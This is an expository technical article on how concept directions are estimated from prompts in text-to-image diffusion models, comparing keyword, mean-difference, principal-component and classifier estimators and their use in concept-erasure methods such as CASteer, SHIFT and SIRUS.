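# Estimating concept directions from prompts in text-to-image models, and why the choice of prompts changes the result

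## What is a concept direction in a text-to-image model?

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many of these models, including the Stable Diffusion series and FLUX, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, with the prompt influencing every step. The model represents both the prompt and the unfinished picture as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers assume that when a concept like "nudity" or "Van Gogh's style" is added or removed, this representation changes along a particular vector, called the concept direction. If they are right, removing that direction from the representation removes the concept from the picture and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers estimate the direction from a set of prompts, and a different set gives a different estimate. How much that matters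 depends first on what the vectors are and where they are in the model.

### From prompt to image

*STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "a man riding a bicycle" to explain how Stable Diffusion handles text. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It adds a start token before them and an end-of-text token after them, then pads the sequence to 77 tokens. This prompt becomes five text tokens (one per word), two boundary tokens and seventy padding tokens.

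A text encoder turns the 77 tokens into 77 vectors, which together make up the text embedding. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. In CLIP's text encoder, the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The vector for "man" therefore contains no information about the bicycle, while the end-of-text vector can depend on the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combine CLIP with T5, a language model from Google whose encoder lets every vector depend on the whole prompt.

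Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, point out that CLIP's training optimises only the end-of-text vector, as a summary of the caption, yet Stable Diffusion conditions on all 77 token vectors. Version 1.4 pads prompts by repeating the end-of-text token, so a short prompt gives the image generator dozens of near copies of one summary. Kim and No tested the effect on 458 prompts for which the model reproduces a training image. When they set the vectors of the prompt's words to zero, the result still resembled the training image, scoring 0.42 on a copy-detection measure where they count anything above 0.5 as a copy. When they kept the word vectors and zeroed the end-of-text and padding vectors, the score fell to 0.04 and the images collapsed.

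Memorised prompts are unusual, but *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* had already reported a similar result in 2024. The study swapped the end-of-text vectors between the two prompts in each of 3,000 pairs and concluded that these vectors affect the picture more than the word vectors do. Editing only the vector at the word "nude" may therefore leave much of the concept's influence in place.

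Other generators behave differently. In an experiment on six models, *Padding Tone* (2025) replaced the padding vectors with ones that contained no information from the prompt. Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX still produced almost the same images. For Stable Diffusion 2, this may be because its padding no longer repeats the end-of-text token, as Kim and No note of version 2.1.

The text embedding reaches the picture through attention. In the Stable Diffusion models up to XL this is cross-attention. Each position *z* of the unfinished picture gives a query, *Q* = *zW*<sub>Q</sub>, and each text vector *c* gives a key, *K* = *cW*<sub>K</sub>, and a value, *V* = *cW*<sub>V</sub>, where the *W*s are matrices that training has fixed. The output is

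softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V W*<sub>O</sub>,

with *d* the length of a key. The softmax converts the match between a query and the keys into weights that add up to one, so every position in the picture receives a weighted average of the values, which the matrix *W*<sub>O</sub> then maps into the generator's own space.

Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, split this formula into two parts. The queries and keys determine where in the picture a token has influence, and the product *W*<sub>V</sub>*W*<sub>O</sub> determines what the token contributes there. This product is a linear map that stays the same at every denoising step, so adding a vector *v* to a token's text vector shifts its contribution by *vW*<sub>V</sub>*W*<sub>O</sub>, regardless of the rest of the prompt. The attention weights also shift, because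 the keys depend on the text, so the whole effect is not linear. Still, the linear map gives some reason to expect that a direction among text vectors will have an orderly effect on images.

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 instead use joint attention, which processes text and image vectors as one set. Each block of the network updates both, so the text vectors change as the image is generated. *Padding Tone* reports that in FLUX, padding positions that start with almost no information about the prompt accumulate it during this process. A direction that fits the text encoder's output may therefore not fit the same vectors halfway through generation.

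The last stage is the denoising itself. It begins with *z*<sub>T</sub>, an array of pure noise in the format of a compressed picture. At step *t* the network predicts the noise in *z*<sub>t</sub> from the array, the step number and the text embedding *e*, and the program subtracts it. Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DSS*, write this in simplified form as

*z*<sub>t−1</sub> = *z*<sub>t</sub> − ε(*z*<sub>t</sub>, *t*, *e*).

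After the final step a decoder turns the compressed picture into pixels.

### The idea of a direction, and its origin in word vectors

The idea that a concept is a direction predates text-to-image models. It comes from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, recounted what became the standard example. If you subtract the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and add the vector for "Woman", the word nearest to the result is "Queen". The difference between the vectors for "Man" and "Woman" seems to be about the same as the difference between those for "King" and "Queen", and this shared difference is a direction for gender.

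The example makes the method look a little better than it is. In their tests, Mikolov and colleagues excluded the words in the question from the search, so "King" could not be the answer. On a test of nearly 20,000 such analogies, one of their two new architectures answered 55 per cent of the semantic questions and 59 per cent of the grammatical ones correctly. The scoring was strict and counted synonyms as mistakes. In these vectors, the steps between words with the same relationship tended strongly to be parallel, but there were many exceptions.

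To work with directions one needs a measure of agreement and a way of taking a direction out. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

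Suppose now that embeddings had only two coordinates, that a concept had the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8), whose length is 1, and that some prompt had the embedding *e* = (2, 1). The dot product *e*·*v* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the cosine is 2/√5, about 0.89. The component of *e* along *v* is (*e*·*v*)*v* = (1.2, 1.6). Subtract it and what remains is

*e* − (*e*·*v*)*v* = (0.8, −0.6),

whose dot product with *v* is zero. The subtraction is itself a projection, onto everything perpendicular to *v*, and in work on erasure the bare word "projection" usually has this meaning. For a concept subspace, the span of several directions, one picks perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span it and subtracts the component along each.

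The other common operation adds the same multiple α*v* to every embedding. Projection instead subtracts each embedding's own component along *v*, so an embedding perpendicular to *v* is unchanged. However, projection depends on having the right *v*. With the wrong estimate (1, 0), the remainder in the example would be (0, 1), which still has a component of 0.8 along the true direction.

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) set the precedent for removing a concept in this way. It presents a method for removing gender stereotypes from word embeddings trained on Google News. The method takes the difference between the two embeddings in each of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and extracts one main direction *g* from the ten differences. It then subtracts the component along *g* from words that ought to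 be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescales each result to length 1. Words with gender in their definition keep that component, so someone has to specify which words to leave unchanged.

Much of the difficulty with prompts already appears in that work. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the ten differences were not parallel, though they had expected them to be roughly the same. The pairs carried different stereotypes, some words had second meanings (one can "grandfather" a regulation), and a finite body of text adds noise. When they used single pairs to sort words that are male or female by definition, "she" and "he" sorted 92 per cent correctly, while "Mary" and "John" sorted only 75 per cent correctly. They also report that 327 occupation words had an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with *g*, and took this as confirmation that many such words have a substantial gender component. Two random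 vectors with 300 coordinates, the number in these embeddings, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so cosines in spaces of this size are hard to interpret without a baseline.

### How far the hypothesis holds for images

The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that a network represents high-level concepts as directions in the space of its internal vectors. "Linear" can mean several things, and *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three meanings for image and text encoders. The weakest is separability, which requires only that a flat boundary divide examples with the concept from examples without it. The second is the hypothesis proper, which requires that the same step add the concept to every example. Many modern models satisfy separability, but that does not guarantee the second property. The strongest is additive composition, which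 also requires that the vectors of simple concepts sum to the vector of their combination. Erasing a concept by projection requires the second property, and evidence that a simple classifier can detect the concept does not establish it.

In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of whether image generators represent a concept as a straight line. They chose concepts with natural intermediate stages, such as hair that is straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly or coily, and prompted FLUX.1 for each of the five stages from the same initial noise. They then compared the activations, the vectors that the network computes while generating the image. If the concept were a straight line, the three middle stages would lie on the line between the two ends, but they lay well off it. Moving step by step along the straight direction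 left the hair unchanged for a while and then switched it abruptly to the other extreme.

The straight direction still reached both ends, however. Erasure mostly depends on whether a concept is present at all, so curvature affects it less than it affects a gradual edit. Gong and colleagues build an erasure method that assumes only that a direction is approximately right near a concept.

### Four places to look for a direction

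To interpret a result about "the direction of nudity", readers need to know which vectors it concerns. Butt and colleagues sort earlier work into methods that operate on activations and methods that operate on text embeddings, but a finer division is helpful.

The text embedding itself has one vector per token. A method can apply a single direction at all 77 positions or compute a separate one for each. It must also specify how to treat the end-of-text and padding positions, which matter a lot in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each vector also reflects the words before it, so the same word usually has different vectors in different prompts.

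Many calculations are simpler with a pooled embedding, which is one vector for the whole prompt. This can be the end-of-text vector, which CLIP's training has made into a summary, or an average over the tokens, which Bae and colleagues use. Pooling discards the information about which word contributed what. Averaging over all 77 positions would also give the words of a short prompt very little weight, since the words in "a man riding a bicycle" fill only five of those positions.

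The generator's own vectors lie further into the model. They include the values and outputs of cross-attention and the updates that whole blocks make. There are separate vectors for each layer, denoising step and image patch. Butt and colleagues worked with a single block of FLUX.1, where one image at one step gives 4,096 vectors of 3,072 numbers each. A direction in this space is closer to the visible result, but it is specific to its layer and possibly to a stage of denoising.

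Finally, a concept direction can be computed from the model's noise prediction, also called the score because, up to a scale factor, it estimates the direction in which the unfinished image would become more probable. Generators routinely compute this prediction twice, with and without the prompt, and amplify the difference to make the image follow the prompt more closely. The same subtraction with a concept's name as the prompt gives a direction for that concept. This direction depends on the current state of the image, so the program has to recompute it at each step, and there is no fixed vector to store and examine.

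These spaces are connected, but a finding in one may not hold in another. The map from text vectors to cross-attention values is linear, but almost every later step is nonlinear.

### Erasing a concept

Gong and colleagues define the aim of concept erasure as preventing a concept from appearing in the image while preserving everything else the prompt specifies. Filtering words is not enough to do this, because a prompt can produce a nude figure without containing any word for nudity. Erasure can fail by leaving some of the target concept behind (residual concept) or by harming concepts that were meant to stay (collateral damage).

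One family of methods retrains the generator or fine-tunes its weights. According to Gong and colleagues, this often gives stable suppression of the concepts chosen in advance, but it requires repeated optimisation and access to the weights, and it adapts slowly when someone wants to add a new concept. Using a direction takes much less computation. Projection needs one dot product and one subtraction per vector, which is negligible beside a single denoising step. Estimating a direction among text embeddings also takes little computation, because it needs only the text encoder and a list of prompts. Estimating one among activations takes more, because it requires running the generator.

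Bae and colleagues tested a way to erase concepts without retraining the model. They compared pooled embeddings of prompts with and without a concept ("a mountain in Van Gogh style" and "a mountain") to find which components of the value-output matrices respond most to the difference. To erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they set the top 20 per cent of the components to zero. On I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a nudity detector flagged 25 per cent of the unedited model's output and 4.2 per cent of the edited model's. With ESD, a well-known fine-tuning method, it flagged 13 per cent.

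The edit did worse against prompts that attackers had optimised to bring the concept back. On one set from the Ring-A-Bell benchmark, it cut the rate from 98 to 41 per cent. This is again better than ESD (77 per cent) but far behind RECE, a method that rewrites the weights by formula and got the rate down to 10.5 per cent, so this kind of edit needs advantages other than strength to justify it.

Researchers can also inspect a concept direction before removing it. Bae and colleagues took the difference between prompts with and without nudity, kept the part that lay along the chosen components, and ranked all 49,408 entries of CLIP's vocabulary by cosine similarity to the result. Words such as "nude", "topless" and "nsfw" ranked near the top. So did words for related concepts, which the edit would weaken along with the target.

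## How is a direction or subspace computed from prompts?

Every estimate starts from a list of prompts, each represented by a vector in the model space that the method uses. The vectors for prompts that contain the concept are *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, with average *x̄*, and those for prompts without it are *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, with average *ȳ*. An estimator is a rule that turns these vectors into a direction or a subspace. Researchers mostly use one of five: the embedding of a keyword, the mean difference, the principal components of concept prompts, the principal components of pair differences, and the normal vector of a linear classifier. Different estimators can give perpendicular results on the same prompts.

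Four prompts are enough to show this. Suppose that vectors had only two coordinates, the first for Van Gogh's style (the concept) and the second for the scene, positive for a beach and negative for a city:

| Prompt | Vector (concept, scene) |
|---|---|
| "a beach in Van Gogh style" | (1, 4) |
| "a city in Van Gogh style" | (1, −4) |
| "a beach" | (0, 4) |
| "a city" | (0, −4) |

The correct direction is the concept axis, (1, 0). The two scenes are 8 apart and the style adds only 1, as one might expect when the prompts describe very different scenes.

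### Keywords, pairs and averages

The simplest estimator encodes the concept's name and scales the result to length 1:

*v* = *E*(keyword) / ‖*E*(keyword)‖,

where *E* is the text encoder. This needs no prompt set at all. However, the vector contains everything the encoder produces for that text, including whatever it produces for any short prompt. In the example, if the keyword had the vector (1, 4), its cosine with the concept axis would be 1/√17, or about 0.24.

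Subtracting a neutral prompt removes what the two have in common. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) computes a direction for eyeglasses by subtracting the CLIP embedding of "a face" from that of "a face with Eyeglasses". In the example, (1, 4) − (0, 4) = (1, 0), so one contrastive pair is sufficient. That is because the example assumes that the style adds the same step to every scene. In a real encoder the step varies from one prompt to the next, which is the reason for averaging over many pairs:

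*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) = *x̄* − *ȳ*.

This is the mean-difference estimate. The two averages in the example are (1, 0) and (0, 0), and their difference again points along the concept axis.

The second equality in the formula means that the pairing does not affect the result. If you subtract the plain city from the painted beach and the plain beach from the painted city, the differences are (1, 8) and (1, −8), and their average is still (1, 0). But both groups need to contain the same scenes in the same proportions. If you add a second copy of "a beach in Van Gogh style" to the concept prompts alone, the mean difference becomes (1, 4/3), whose cosine with the concept axis is only 0.6.

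Averaging over many sentences is older than concept erasure in diffusion models. *StyleCLIP* (2021) used text to edit the output of StyleGAN, an earlier kind of image generator. It took 80 sentence templates, such as "a bad photo of a {}" and "a painting of a {}", from work on image classification, and filled each once with a neutral description and once with a target description. It then averaged the CLIP embeddings of each group and normalised the difference between the two averages. This was meant to reduce noise in the text embeddings, since the same averaging had raised CLIP's classification accuracy by 3.5 per cent. *Robust Text-driven Image Editing Method that Adaptively Explores Directions in Latent Spaces* (2023) writes the calculation as the target embedding minus the neutral embedding, averaged over templates, which is the formula above.

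*Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023), which introduced pix2pix-zero, applied the idea to diffusion models. To turn a cat into a dog, it collects many sentences about each animal, either from GPT-3 or from preset prompts, and adds the mean difference between their CLIP embeddings to the embedding of the original prompt. This calculation takes about five seconds, and the paper reports that using many sentences gave a more robust direction than using a single word. *ReGeneration Learning of Diffusion Models with Rich Prompts for Zero-Shot Image Translation* (2023) uses the same formula with sentences from GPT-3. Because a language model writes the cat and dog sentences separately rather than as contrastive pairs, they can differ in more than the animal. If the cats are on sofas and the dogs are in parks, the direction will also include the change of setting.

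### Principal components

A principal component is a direction of greatest variance. For vectors *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ with average *z̄*, the first is the unit vector *v* that maximises

Σ ((*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)·*v*)².

The second maximises the same sum among the directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix routine, finds them all at once and ranks them. The subtraction of *z̄* is called centring. If you skip it, the routine maximises Σ (*z*ᵢ·*v*)² instead, and the two sums are related by

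Σ (*z*ᵢ·*v*)² = Σ ((*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)·*v*)² + *n*(*z̄*·*v*)².

The last term is large for directions that lie along the average, and centring removes it. On the four prompts, the choice of input and the decision to centre give these results:

| Vectors | Centred? | First direction | Share of the sum along the concept axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four prompts | yes | scene | 1.5% |
| The two concept prompts | yes | scene | 0% |
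| The two concept prompts | no | scene | 5.9% |
| Differences within the same scene | no | concept | 100% |
| Differences within the same scene | yes | none | – |
| Differences across scenes | no | scene | 1.5% |

With all four prompts, the first component is the scene axis, because the scenes vary more than the style does. For two groups of equal size, the variance along *v* is the average variance within the groups plus a quarter of the squared gap between their means. In the example, the gap gives a variance of 1/4 along the concept axis, and the scenes, at ±4, give a variance of 16 along the scene axis. The first component would be the concept axis only if the scenes lay within 0.5 of zero.

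Centring the two concept prompts on their own average removes the concept. Their average is (1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 4) and (0, −4). Both prompts have the same amount of Van Gogh's style, so no principal component can contain it. Projecting out the first component would then remove the difference between beach and city and leave the style untouched.

Principal components work better on differences between paired prompts, because the subtraction has already cancelled the scene. Bolukbasi and colleagues extracted their gender direction this way from ten word pairs. The differences should not then be centred, because both differences in the example are (1, 0) and subtracting their average leaves nothing. The pairing also affects the principal components, though not the mean difference. If each pair combines prompts from different scenes, the differences become (1, 8) and (1, −8).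 Their first component is the scene axis, although their average is still the concept axis. Despite this extra fragility, principal components are useful when the differences are not parallel, because they can supply several directions, whereas the mean difference always supplies one.

### Subspaces built from concept prompts alone

Some methods use no neutral prompts, so their results depend heavily on whether they keep the average embedding. An early example is *Training-free Editioning of Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to do the reverse of erasure and make a "cat edition" of Stable Diffusion that draws cats even when the prompt asks for a dog. The method generates many prompts with "cat" as the subject and different verbs, prepositions and objects. It applies principal component analysis to their CLIP embeddings and keeps enough components to explain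 95 per cent of the variance. It then replaces a user's prompt embedding with its projection onto this subspace, rescaled to the original length.

Wang and colleagues omit centring when they project because they conjecture that the embeddings of a concept lie on a thin spherical shell around the origin. Vectors on such a shell have nearly the same length, but their average need not be zero. In the example, (1, 4) and (1, −4) both have length √17, so they lie on one circle around the origin, yet their average is (1, 0). The average of the cat prompts contains what they all share, and a cat edition must keep that part. The edits in their tests evidently kept it, since they report that CLIP matched most of the edited images to the edition's concept with an average probability above 0.9.

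Chen and Feng (2026), in *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models*, introduced SIRUS, which builds a subspace for erasing a concept in video generators. It starts from a list of aliases, or different words for the concept. SIRUS inserts each alias into templates such as "a clip featuring [alias]", encodes the resulting prompts and keeps only the vectors at the positions of the alias. It then stacks these vectors, centres them and computes their singular directions. The user sets a maximum number of directions and can also choose to keep only enough to account for a given share of the variance.

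SIRUS can then put the normalised average of the samples at the start of the list of singular directions, and a final step makes all the directions in the list perpendicular to each other. Chen and Feng give no reason for this option, but the worked example suggests that the average restores what the aliases have in common, which centring removed. In the example, the centred concept prompts give only (0, 1), and adding the average of the prompts before centring supplies the missing (1, 0).

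After this repair, the basis in the example spans the whole plane, so projecting it out would delete the scene along with the style. The damage is probably smaller in SIRUS, because the vectors come from the alias positions alone and much of their variation should be between aliases. Covering that variation is useful if users may phrase the concept in different ways. But some of the variation comes from the templates, and the projection removes that too.

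SIRUS uses the same basis to find the words it should edit. It scores each token by its largest cosine with any of the basis vectors *b*ₖ, and for a triggered token *e* it computes

*e*′ = *e* − α Σ (*e*·*b*ₖ) *b*ₖ,

with α setting the strength. Without the average, a token that contained only what the aliases share would score near zero and escape detection. There is a further difficulty with the sign. Singular value decomposition does not determine whether a direction is *v* or −*v*, which makes no difference to a projection but does change a cosine. The published score takes no absolute value, so a token that lies along −*b*ₖ gets no credit for it.

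The evidence on how much the subspace contributes comes from a video generator, CogVideoX. Chen and Feng tested it on nudity prompts and counted a video as a success if a classifier found nudity in fewer than 4 of 16 sampled frames. The full method succeeded on 80 per cent of videos. Removing the subspace projection lowered success to 62 per cent, and removing another component, which subtracts a concept direction computed from noise predictions, lowered it to 42 per cent. The projection therefore helps, but less than subtracting that direction does. Chen and Feng did not test the basis with and without the average.

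### The normal vector of a linear classifier

A linear classifier separates the two groups of vectors by a flat boundary, *w*·*z* + *b* = 0. The vector *w* is perpendicular to the boundary, so *v* = *w*/‖*w*‖ points from the prompts without the concept to those with it. Many boundaries may separate the groups, and a support vector machine (SVM) finds the one with the widest margin, the gap between the boundary and the nearest vectors on either side. In the example, this boundary runs halfway between the groups, where the concept coordinate is 0.5, and *w* points along the concept axis.

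Only the vectors nearest the boundary determine the SVM's normal, so the duplicate beach prompt that tilted the mean difference to (1, 4/3) would leave the normal unchanged. But this means a handful of prompts may determine the whole direction, whereas the mean difference weights every prompt equally. A flat boundary can also almost always separate a set as small as forty vectors with 3,072 coordinates each, however they are labeled, so success on the training prompts is weak evidence that the normal represents the concept. Researchers have to test the classifier on other prompts, and even success there shows only that the two groups can be separated.

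### Mean differences inside the generator

Two recent erasure methods apply the mean difference to activations, but in different parts of different networks. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, use the outputs of cross-attention in models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generate images from pairs such as "A picture of a man, baroque style" and "A picture of a man", and record the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. For each layer and step they average over all image patches and all pairs, which gives *c̄*⁺ with the concept and *c̄*⁻ without it, and compute

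*s* = (*c̄*⁺ − *c̄*⁻) / ‖*c̄*⁺ − *c̄*⁻‖.

The result is a separate direction for each layer and step. The paper prints the denominator as a squared norm, which must be a mistake, because *s* is a vector of length 1 in the later formulas. Gaintseva and colleagues use 50 prompt pairs for a concrete concept such as the cartoon dog Snoopy and 210 for an abstract one such as nudity.

During generation, CASteer changes the output *c* at each patch to *c* − β(*s*·*c*)*s*. With β = 1, this is a projection that removes the component along *s*. Gaintseva and colleagues set β = 2, which reverses that component and keeps the length of *c* the same. In their preferred version, they edit only the patches where *s*·*c* is positive. In a Snoopy image from the larger model SDXL, at the one layer and step they show, *s*·*c* is high on the patches that form Snoopy and low elsewhere. It is also low throughout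 images of a dog or of Pikachu. The direction can therefore be used to locate a concept in an image, even though it was computed by averaging over patches, which discards their positions.

On the I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit reduced the number of exposed body parts found by a nudity detector from 646 to 7. That is a strong result for an estimate made by subtraction and averaging, although it is partly due to the edit being applied at doubled strength and only to some patches.

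FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, had to take their vectors from somewhere else. They chose the text vectors as they leave each of the 19 blocks in FLUX.1 that process text and image vectors side by side. For every block and every token position *j*, they compute

Δⱼ = (1/*n*) Σ (*X*ₖⱼ⁺ − *X*ₖⱼ⁻),  *v*ⱼ = Δⱼ / ‖Δⱼ‖,

where *X*ₖⱼ⁺ and *X*ₖⱼ⁻ are the vectors at that position for the two prompts of pair *k*. To suppress the concept they subtract a multiple of *v*ⱼ. They also steer FLUX's pooled CLIP embedding.

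They record the vectors at a block's output so that the direction includes any difference already present in the block's input. A block adds an update *R* to its input text vector *X*, so its output is *X* + *R*. If the direction came from the updates alone, using it to turn *R*⁻ into *R*⁺ would give *X*⁻ + *R*⁺, whereas a prompt with the concept would give *X*⁺ + *R*⁺. The result would lack the input difference, *X*⁺ − *X*⁻. This argument is exact for a single pair of prompts and approximate for an average over many.

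Konovalova and colleagues use 20 pairs of prompts for an object or a style. For nudity, they combine 15 descriptions of people with 9 contexts, such as "on a beach" or "smiling", and append ", nudity" to each of the 135 combinations. They use the same starting noise for both prompts in a pair, so that random differences between images do not affect the estimate. They compute the direction only at the first denoising step and reuse it at the others. In a test on Snoopy, computing a separate direction for each step did not erase the character any better.

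By default, SHIFT uses a support vector machine (SVM) only to set the strength of the edit. For each block, Konovalova and colleagues average the text vectors over all token positions and train a linear SVM to distinguish prompts with the concept from prompts without it. The multiple of *v*ⱼ they subtract increases with the SVM's confidence that the concept is still present. It also depends on the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of the user's prompt and the concept's name, so the method uses the keyword estimator too. On I2P, the full method reduced detections of exposed body parts in FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast version of the model, from 612 to 105.

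They also tried the SVM's normal as the direction itself, though only in a variant of SHIFT that edits attention outputs. The test concept was Snoopy. They measured erasure by CLIP score, the agreement that CLIP finds between an image and a text, and the change to images of other characters by FID, a distance between two sets of images:

| Direction | CLIP score for "Snoopy" (lower is better) | FID for SpongeBob images (lower is better) |
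|---|---|---|
| No edit | 28.3 | – |
| Mean difference, one per token position | 15.9 | 143.3 |
| Mean difference, averaged over positions | 22.8 | 126.9 |
| SVM normal | 23.9 | 118.4 |

The SVM normal and the averaged mean difference performed almost alike. Keeping a separate direction for each token position led to far stronger erasure but also more damage to SpongeBob. The experiment used only one target and one nominal strength, so it is too limited to rank the estimators in general, but it suggests that how token positions are handled can matter more than whether the direction comes from a mean or a classifier.

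### What the formulas leave open

**Token position.** A prompt has many vectors, so a method that computes *x̄* must also specify which of them to use as *x*. StyleCLIP uses CLIP's single summary vector, and SIRUS uses the vectors at the alias. Wang and colleagues join all 77 token vectors, each with 768 numbers, end to end into one vector with 59,136 coordinates. *Concept Lancet* (2025), an image-editing method, does the same with about 30 sentences per concept.

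Joining the vectors preserves word order, but the same word occupies different coordinates when its position changes. Wang and colleagues' prompts follow a fixed template, so "cat" stays in roughly the same place. *Concept Lancet* uses sentences with no fixed template. For the concept "fluffy", one begins "Fluffy clouds drift lazily" and another "Freshly fallen snow", so averaging over them blurs the word's own contribution and mainly preserves what reaches the end-of-text and padding positions. SHIFT has a milder form of this problem. Its base prompts range from "man" to "group of people" with a context added, so "nudity" appears at different positions in different pairs.

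**Centring.** Subtracting the average of the neutral prompts, instead of the average of the concept prompts, preserves the concept. In the example, the neutral average *ȳ* is (0, 0), so the concept prompts remain (1, 4) and (1, −4). However, the scene still dominates the first component.

**Normalisation.** A method can scale each prompt's vector to length 1 before averaging, so that longer vectors do not count for more, or it can scale only the final direction. Projection requires the final direction to have length 1. If a method instead subtracts a fixed multiple of the direction, the scaling determines how much is subtracted. SHIFT scales the direction at each token position separately, so a position where the concept made almost no difference, and where Δⱼ is mostly noise, gets a direction as long as the one at the position where the concept made the most difference.

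The keyword, the mean difference and a single classifier each give one direction. Principal component analysis can give several, and the number to keep is usually chosen by setting a share of the variance that they must explain together. That share reflects how much the prompts vary along each direction, not how closely the direction relates to the concept. For the two concept prompts, without centring, the scene axis accounts for 94.1 per cent of the sum of squares, so a threshold of 95 per cent would keep both axes. If the scenes lay at ±5 instead of ±4, the scene axis would account for 96.2 per cent, and the same threshold would keep it and discard the style axis.

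*Concept Lancet* handles several directions at once without ranking them by variance. It computes one vector for each concept that might be relevant to a picture, including those that should stay, and makes these the columns of a matrix *D*. For a representation *u* of the source image or its prompt, it finds the coefficients *w* that minimise

‖*u* − *Dw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖₁,

where the second term, the sum of the absolute coefficients times a constant λ, pushes most of them to zero. To edit the picture, it replaces the source concept's column with the target's, keeps the coefficients, and adds back the part of *u* that the columns could not explain. If "beach" and "Van Gogh" have overlapping directions, the fit divides the overlap between them, whereas a separate projection for each would count it twice. The division is only as good as the list of concepts, because a scene without a column of its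 own can still end up in the coefficient for the style.

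## When do contrastive prompts isolate the intended concept?

The difference between two prompts' vectors isolates the intended concept only if the prompts differ in nothing else. Comparing their wording can't establish this, because a prompt also influences things it doesn't mention. For "a portrait of a mathematician", Stable Diffusion draws a man almost every time, so the difference between that prompt and "a portrait of a nurse" could reflect sex as well as profession. The mathematician example comes from *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023), which also gives a condition under which the difference isolates the intended concept.

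### The condition for noise predictions

Wang and colleagues treat each prompt as a probability distribution over concepts. The distribution for "a person" covers both men and women because the prompt doesn't specify sex. Suppose *Z* is the concept to isolate and *W* is everything else in the picture, whether or not the prompt mentions it. Two prompts form a clean contrast for *Z* if they have different distributions over *Z* and the same distribution over *W*, and if *Z* and *W* are independent within each prompt. "A man" and "a woman" meet this condition if the model produces the same mix of ages, clothes and backgrounds for both.

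The proof concerns the score that a diffusion model's noise prediction estimates, which is ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) for an image *y* and a prompt *x*. The proof also needs an assumption called causal separability: the image must consist of a part that depends only on *Z*, a part that depends only on *W*, and a remainder that depends on neither. The probability of the image is then a product of separate factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and so is the score:

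*s*(*y*) = *s*<sub>Z</sub>(*y*) + *s*<sub>W</sub>(*y*) + *s*₀(*y*).

If two prompts have the same distribution over *W*, subtracting their scores cancels the last two terms and leaves only the effect of *Z*. The score differences between all such pairs of prompts span the concept subspace at *y*.

A concept with *L* possible values has a subspace of at most *L* − 1 dimensions, so few prompts are needed to span it. The score of a mixture, such as "a person", is a weighted average of the scores of the single values. Because the weights add up to one, every difference between two scores is a combination of the *L* − 1 differences between the score of one chosen value and the scores of the other values. For a concept with two values, a single pair of prompts is enough.

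When a concept is made up of several attributes that affect the image separately, the upper bounds on their dimensions add. If style consisted of palette, brushwork and texture, with five values each, the 125 possible styles would span at most 12 dimensions. For their style subspace, Wang and colleagues put 28 styles suggested by ChatGPT into the template "a portrait of a mathematician in [style] style".

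The program has to recompute this subspace at every denoising step, so 28 style prompts add 28 noise predictions to a step that normally needs two. A fixed direction among text embeddings would avoid these extra predictions, but Wang and colleagues warn that their bounds on the dimension depend on the special structure of the score and may not hold for other representations. The sum above comes from taking the logarithm of a probability, and nothing comparable is known about the output of a text encoder. Even a concept with two values might therefore need several directions among text embeddings.

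The evidence for directions among text embeddings is experimental. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) reports that diffusion models respond in meaningful ways to small shifts in CLIP's token vectors. This makes it reasonable to look for directions among those vectors, but it does not guarantee that a matched pair of prompts will yield the right one.

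### When separability fails

Matched prompts can also fail when the assumption about images is wrong. Sex looks different in deer and in humans (male deer have antlers and men do not), so there is no species-independent direction for the prompts to isolate. Wang and colleagues computed a direction for sex from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", but it failed to make "a portrait of a nurse" male. Better matching would not have helped, because the two deer prompts already had the same setting and almost the same wording. A direction computed from "a man" and "a woman" did work on portraits of people, which suggests taking the contrast from the kind of subject that the edit will be applied to.

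The main test of the method on images was a rater study with Stable Diffusion. Wang and colleagues combined seven styles with seven subjects that rarely occur together, such as a Baroque painting of a nuclear power plant, and so obtained 49 pairs of content and style. Ten raters compared the output of three methods with one reference image for the style and one for the content:

| Raters' choice | Share of cases |
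|---|---|
| Concept algebra | 0.476 |
| Composition | 0.164 |
| Direct prompting | 0.162 |
| All bad | 0.198 |

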